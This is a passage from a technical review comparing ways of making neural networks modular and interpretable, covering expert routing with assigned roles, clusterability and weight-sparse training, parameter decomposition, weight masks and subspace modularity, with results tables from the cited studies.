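The researchers tested whether explanations of the model's predictions were faithful, meaning that they highlighted the inputs the model really relied on. If so, hiding the highlighted features should lower the predicted class's score more than hiding random ones. Similarly, keeping only the highlighted features should preserve the score better than keeping random ones. The table shows these two advantages over random features, with and without roles. It also shows the effect of a penalty on experts whose hidden states are too similar:

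| Training | Advantage when hiding features | Advantage when keeping features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither roles nor penalty | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Penalty only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Roles and penalty | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Roles alone did not make the explanations more faithful. The combination did best, but its first score had a standard deviation of 11.4 points over three runs. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty from 18 values, largely by how it affected the same measure on separate data. The version with only roles had no comparable tuning.

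A test on artificial data shows more directly how little the names meant. The researchers knew which of the four experts should handle each type of problem, so they could measure how much of the router's weight went to the correct one. With roles alone, the correct expert received between 16 and 31 per cent. The average was 24 per cent, about the same as the 25 per cent it would have received from an even split. The penalty raised the average to 35 per cent, so most of the weight still went to other experts.

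Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to overlap between the experts, which all receive hidden states from the same earlier layers and learn the same task. InterpretCC and GRAM allow less overlap. An InterpretCC expert can't use another group's features, and labelled virology text can't update GRAM's nuclear physics module. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, training only encourages the experts to follow their roles, so an expert can partly depart from its role if that improves performance on the task.

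### Purposes that nobody can describe

A module can have a known purpose without having a topic. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles so that they could later remove any one article. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines a pseudo-random set of 100 neurons from the pool. Each pool neuron runs only on articles whose sets include it. Replacing an article's set with a similar article's set removed most of the facts found only in the original article, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. The result was close to retraining without the article.

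The designers know exactly which neurons belong to each article. But with 100 of 8,000 neurons per article, each neuron serves about 75,000 unrelated articles. Such a neuron would be hard to describe in words, even though each set it belongs to has a precise and tested function. Ghosal and colleagues chose the sets at random so that articles on similar subjects would not share more neurons than other articles do.

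GRAM's modules have topics that people can name, but those topics cover little of what the model learns. The four topics make up 1 per cent of the training text, and their modules hold about a fifth of the parameters. Grammar, history, arithmetic and everything else go into the core, which is an ordinary network. Covering more topics would require labelled text for each, and on the children's stories isolation became slightly weaker as the number of modules rose from four to 20.

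A learned router doesn't need people to list categories in advance, and it can find groups they would not have thought of. In the network trained on simple drawings, one expert specialised in pencils and other long, straight objects. Someone choosing categories for those drawings would more likely have listed tools, animals and furniture, which would have split that group up.

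## How does routing compare with finding parts in a network that has no router?

A router divides a network into parts before anyone knows which division would suit the task. Without a router, researchers can train the weights to separate into parts, split a trained network's parameters into small pieces, or search an ordinary network for the parts that a chosen function depends on. They have used some of these methods to explain step by step how a part works, but only in small models and on simple tasks. They have rarely attempted this in routing experiments.

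### Strong connections inside, weak ones between

Golechha and colleagues, whose method supplied the clustered baseline in the SCM experiment on images, assign the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix to k clusters. They then train the network to keep its strong connections inside the clusters. Their measure of clusterability is

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

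Suppose a layer connects four inputs to four outputs, and each of two clusters contains two inputs and two outputs. Eight of the 16 weights then lie inside a cluster. If those weights have size 2 and the others have size 1, C is 32/40, or 0.8. If all the weights were the same size, C would be 0.5. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 reached only about 0.6, even though an algorithm had searched for a good division into two clusters.

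Training subtracts λC from the loss, so a higher C lowers the loss. The researchers mostly used four equal clusters and assigned neurons to them arbitrarily, because dividing them more carefully at the start brought no lasting benefit. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) could become completely clustered and still solve its task.

Clustering made the network's circuits smaller. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task, such as recognising ships. To find each circuit, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that made no difference to recognising the class. The circuits in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network contained 61 per cent more parameters on average than those in a clustered one. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connect different clusters, so losing those connections can't explain the difference,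 and training must have reorganised the rest of the network too.

However, the clusters were no more specialised than groups of neurons in an ordinary network. In a clustered version of the language model GPT-2, no cluster could predict the answer alone for 80 per cent of the samples. Another language model, trained on chemistry questions, performed worse with clustering, and none of its clusters specialised in particular kinds of question. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clusters did not bring the interpretability benefits they had expected.

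### Removing nearly all the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections much more severely. They trained small language models on Python code, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually lowered the number they kept. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the hidden state.

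A one-hot router switches off different parameters for different inputs, whereas these models lack the same connections on every input. Training also doesn't sort the remaining connections into modules, so the researchers looked for a circuit for each task. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many neurons and other small units as they could at their average activation without letting the model fall below a fixed level of performance. They measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting its nonzero weights.

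These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. They were also sufficient and necessary for the tasks. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance, while freezing only the circuit severely damaged it.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head, which copies information from one token to another, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

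Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because each bracket contributes less to the average. The complete model did fail on them, and it made more errors as the signal weakened. None of the routing experiments described so far used a module's weights to predict a new failure in this way.

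Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They understood only the general workings of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Knowing the task also helped them trace the circuits. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers think it would be difficult to trace that circuit without examples of the task.

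Whether the circuits reflect what the full model does is disputed. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits differ from the full model's computations. Pruning can mislead because transformers rescale their activations at every layer. After many units are removed, the rescaling amplifies the rest, so a few units can make up for the missing ones in a way that never happens in the full model. This problem doesn't apply to the failure on long lists, which occurred without any pruning.

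### Can people describe single weights?

A weight that belongs to a simple circuit in one task may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights across the kind of text each model was trained on. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing what those tokens had in common. They could then apply the program automatically to new text.

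They then restored the weight only where the description applied. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it in those places removes 0.008 of the increase. The description has then recovered 80 per cent of the effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover little, and a description fails if it covers more than half of all tokens. The researchers required at least 75 per cent recovery in the described places and at most 25 per cent elsewhere. The table shows how many nonzero weights passed reliably on new text:

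| Model | Weights that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

This test is stricter than those applied to most expert labels, because it covers ordinary text and checks what happens when the weight is missing. Most weights failed it even in the sparse models. The comparison also favours sparse models, because few single weights in an ordinary model have much effect and the test is unreliable for very small effects. An ordinary model could have functions that can be described but are spread over many weights. Even a successful description covers when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes.

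The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues suggest combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, so that the model could have more nonzero weights in total while using few of them on any input.

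### Are sparser weights enough?

Removing weights from a trained network takes much less compute, but it doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a transformer that classifies images, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. A measure of how cleanly the weights split into clusters rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70 per cent removed, and to 1.03 with 90 per cent removed. But the circuit for an average class, which included 15 per cent of the units in the original network, grew by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

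The circuits did contain about three and nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The same caveat applies to the 16-fold reduction in the language models, which is also measured in connections. Ten neurons that could each take ten inputs have 100 connections in an ordinary network but might have only 20 in a sparse one. Fewer connections are easier to follow, but comparing the number of units would show whether the sparse models also use fewer steps.

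A penalty on weights during training can separate them by task without a router. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to perform five calculations on the same two numbers, including a + b and ab. They scored the important weights on how exclusively each affected a single calculation. In the deepest of three blocks of weights, the score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with one. The calculations still largely shared the first block. Similarly, routing worked better in later layers of the image classifiers.

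When the researchers kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation, the network still performed it but did worse on the others. Part of that drop is automatic, because each calculation has its own outputs and the procedure also removes weights leading to the other outputs. The score for the deepest block is better evidence because it measures weights that all the calculations could share.

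### Splitting a finished network's weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, leave the original network unchanged and express each of its weight matrices as a sum:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Like the smallest experts described earlier, component c reads one direction in the hidden state, V_c, and writes along one direction, U_c. Δ is whatever the components don't capture, and training keeps it small. A 768 × 768 matrix contains 589,824 weights, but each of its components has only 1,536 numbers. There can be more components than rows or columns, so the method can also separate calculations that share neurons.

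A separate network estimates how much the model needs each component on each token, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Training pushes these importance scores, g_c, towards zero so that as few components as possible count as necessary. To test the scores, the researchers run the model with the altered weights

W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

where each m_c can be anything from g_c to 1, and m_Δ anything from 0 to 1. A component with a score of 1 has to stay fully on. A component with a score of 0 can be on, off or anything between, and the model's output should hardly change. Training uses random values of m_c as well as values that it deliberately searches for because they do the most damage.

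The output has to stay the same under every combination of switched-off components because two components might cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Switching off both changes nothing, so a test that only switched them off together would treat both as unnecessary. Switching off only one changes the score by 5, so this method counts both as necessary.

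The calculation closely resembles that of a router that selects parameters. A learned function uses the network's activations to score many sets of weights, and the model then runs on a weighted combination of them, as in SMEAR. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, discussed the work in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The host said Sharkey had described an earlier version of the method as "model unmerging", as if the network had begun as a giant mixture of experts.

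The importance scores don't have to sum to one, however, so many components can be fully on at once. The selection is also inferred for an already trained network, which doesn't use the scores when it runs and normally uses all its weights. A router's record shows for certain which module ran, while an importance score is a prediction, possibly wrong, of what would happen if some components were removed.

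Estimating importance can also require looking at other tokens. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". An earlier method scored each component from a single token's activations, so it could give both uses of "bank" the same importance, even though the second probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager".

### How well does the decomposition hold up?

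Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were used. Processing a token required 205 of them on average, or between eight and nine per matrix across the 24 matrices. The number per matrix is similar to the number of active experts per layer in many large models, but each component is far smaller than an expert.

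The selected components reproduce the model only approximately. The table shows the loss on new text, leaving out Δ:

| What runs | Loss (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components | 2.72 |
| Unneeded components at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

At a loss of 2.94, perplexity is about 26 per cent higher than in the original model. The original had reached that loss after only 12 per cent of its training. The scores also fail when a search for harmful combinations runs long enough. The divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and 25 nats after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable, but these results mean that "unneeded" components can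 matter in unusual combinations.

The number of components in use seems to depend more on the network than on the designer. When the researchers varied the number available over an eightfold range, the number in use, by a stricter count, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, because transcoders split broad features into narrower ones. Adding routing modules also forces a new division, and SCM's groups of classes stayed only partly the same after such changes.

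To test whether the components were coherent, the researchers asked a language model to pick the odd one out from several passages that needed a component and one that didn't. Once the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1, the components did about as well as features from standard transcoders. One component was active on linking words such as "and" and "but", and another on words for position in time, such as "December".

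In some decompositions, a component that reads and writes a single direction still took part in two unrelated calculations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The researchers added a penalty on frequent use to encourage such components to split. Some components are needed on almost every token. In one pair, which directs attention to the preceding tokens, one component was necessary on 97 per cent of tokens and the other on nearly 100 per cent. This work is not clearly specialised by input, so a one-hot router would have to duplicate it in every module.

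Researchers can also use the components to choose what to change in the model. Bushnaq and colleagues edited some components by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. In the forum post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, further training worked better when it changed only the one component whose label mentioned German exclusively. This was an exploratory test from a short programming event, but it used a label to choose what to change and then checked the result.

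### Which weights does a function need?

Researchers can also choose a function first and look for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that kept or removed each one. They trained the mask on a single function, such as addition, with a penalty for keeping weights. Because each choice was on or off, they trained the mask with a version of the Gumbel and straight-through methods used for routers.

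Csordás and colleagues trained networks to calculate a + b and c + d from four numbers. Both sums need the same operation, so an efficient network could use one module for both. When the researchers removed the weights needed for a + b, a simple feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20 per cent on a + b but was still 94 per cent on c + d. A recurrent network scored 2 per cent on a + b and 100 per cent on c + d. Both networks had therefore learned addition twice, in largely separate weights.

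Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks find it hard to reuse a module because the same weights have to both move information to the right place and transform it. Networks with a router have a separate mechanism for moving information. This argument supports routers as a way to reuse modules, but it doesn't address whether they make modules easier to interpret.

The masks also revealed weights in image classifiers that mattered mainly for one class. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Ordinary training had therefore produced some of the specialisation that routing is meant to create. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, because later studies found that language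 and vision models often do divide tasks into reusable parts.

A mask shows which weights a function needs, but not how they perform it. Masks also cover only the functions that a researcher thought to test, and modules with assigned topics have the same limitation.

### Parts that no single neuron reveals

*RouterInterp* notes that modules in ordinary networks have been hard to find, partly because it isn't clear what form they would take. They don't have to be groups of neurons. In the earlier example of two features stored along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. If each feature served a different task, switching off either neuron would harm both tasks, but removing one direction would harm only one task.

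Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such directions. They transform the hidden state and divide the resulting directions into a group for function A, a group for function B and a remainder. The transformation can be a reordering of the neurons, a rotation of the axes or a more general reversible linear map. They test for a double dissociation, in which removing the first group harms A but not B, and removing the second harms B but not A.

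They tried this on small recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks borrowed from brain research. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a signal, and another was to report the stronger of two signals. The scores for double dissociation depended on the network's nonlinear step:

| Units removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons sorted by task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
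| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Someone who examined only the neurons of the tanh network would conclude that it had no modules for these tasks. The baselines in routing experiments have the same limitation. Rossigneux and Haroun divided their unmodified network into blocks of neurons, so its low score doesn't rule out separable functions in other directions.

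The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated content from artistic style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. They checked whether similar items were close together in the expected group of directions, but didn't test what happened when either function was removed. In one image transformer, images close together in the style directions shared a style 16 times as often as images close together in the content directions. When the method could only reorder neurons, the ratio was 1.1. Style was hard to separate in the ResNet family. In the language models, meaning is easier to match because paraphrases often share words.

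People also have to choose the two functions and supply matching examples, so the method tests a proposed division but doesn't list a network's parts. Separating two functions also doesn't explain the calculation inside either one. Single neurons may still be useful for that. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's, and use neurons to trace circuits.

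The table sets these methods beside one-hot routing, represented by SCM:

| Method | Unit | Who chooses it | Cost | Strongest test passed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot routing (SCM) | Group of neurons | Training, within a fixed number of groups | About one point of accuracy | Removing a module harms its own classes most | Contents unexamined |
| Clusterability training | Cluster of neurons | Designer, arbitrarily | Small on simple tasks | Smaller circuits | No extra specialisation |
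| Weight-sparse training | Weight or small circuit | Training picks the weights, researchers the tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Circuit predicted a failure in the full model | Hard to scale |
| Parameter decomposition | Component with one input and one output direction | Training, on a finished network | Extra training and an approximate copy | Tolerates random removal of unneeded components | Fails under a determined search |
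| Weight masks | Set of weights | Researcher names the function | One mask per function | Removing one sum's weights largely spares the other | Doesn't explain the calculation |
| Subspace modularity | Group of directions | Researcher names two functions | One transformation per pair | Double dissociation in small networks | No removal test in larger models |
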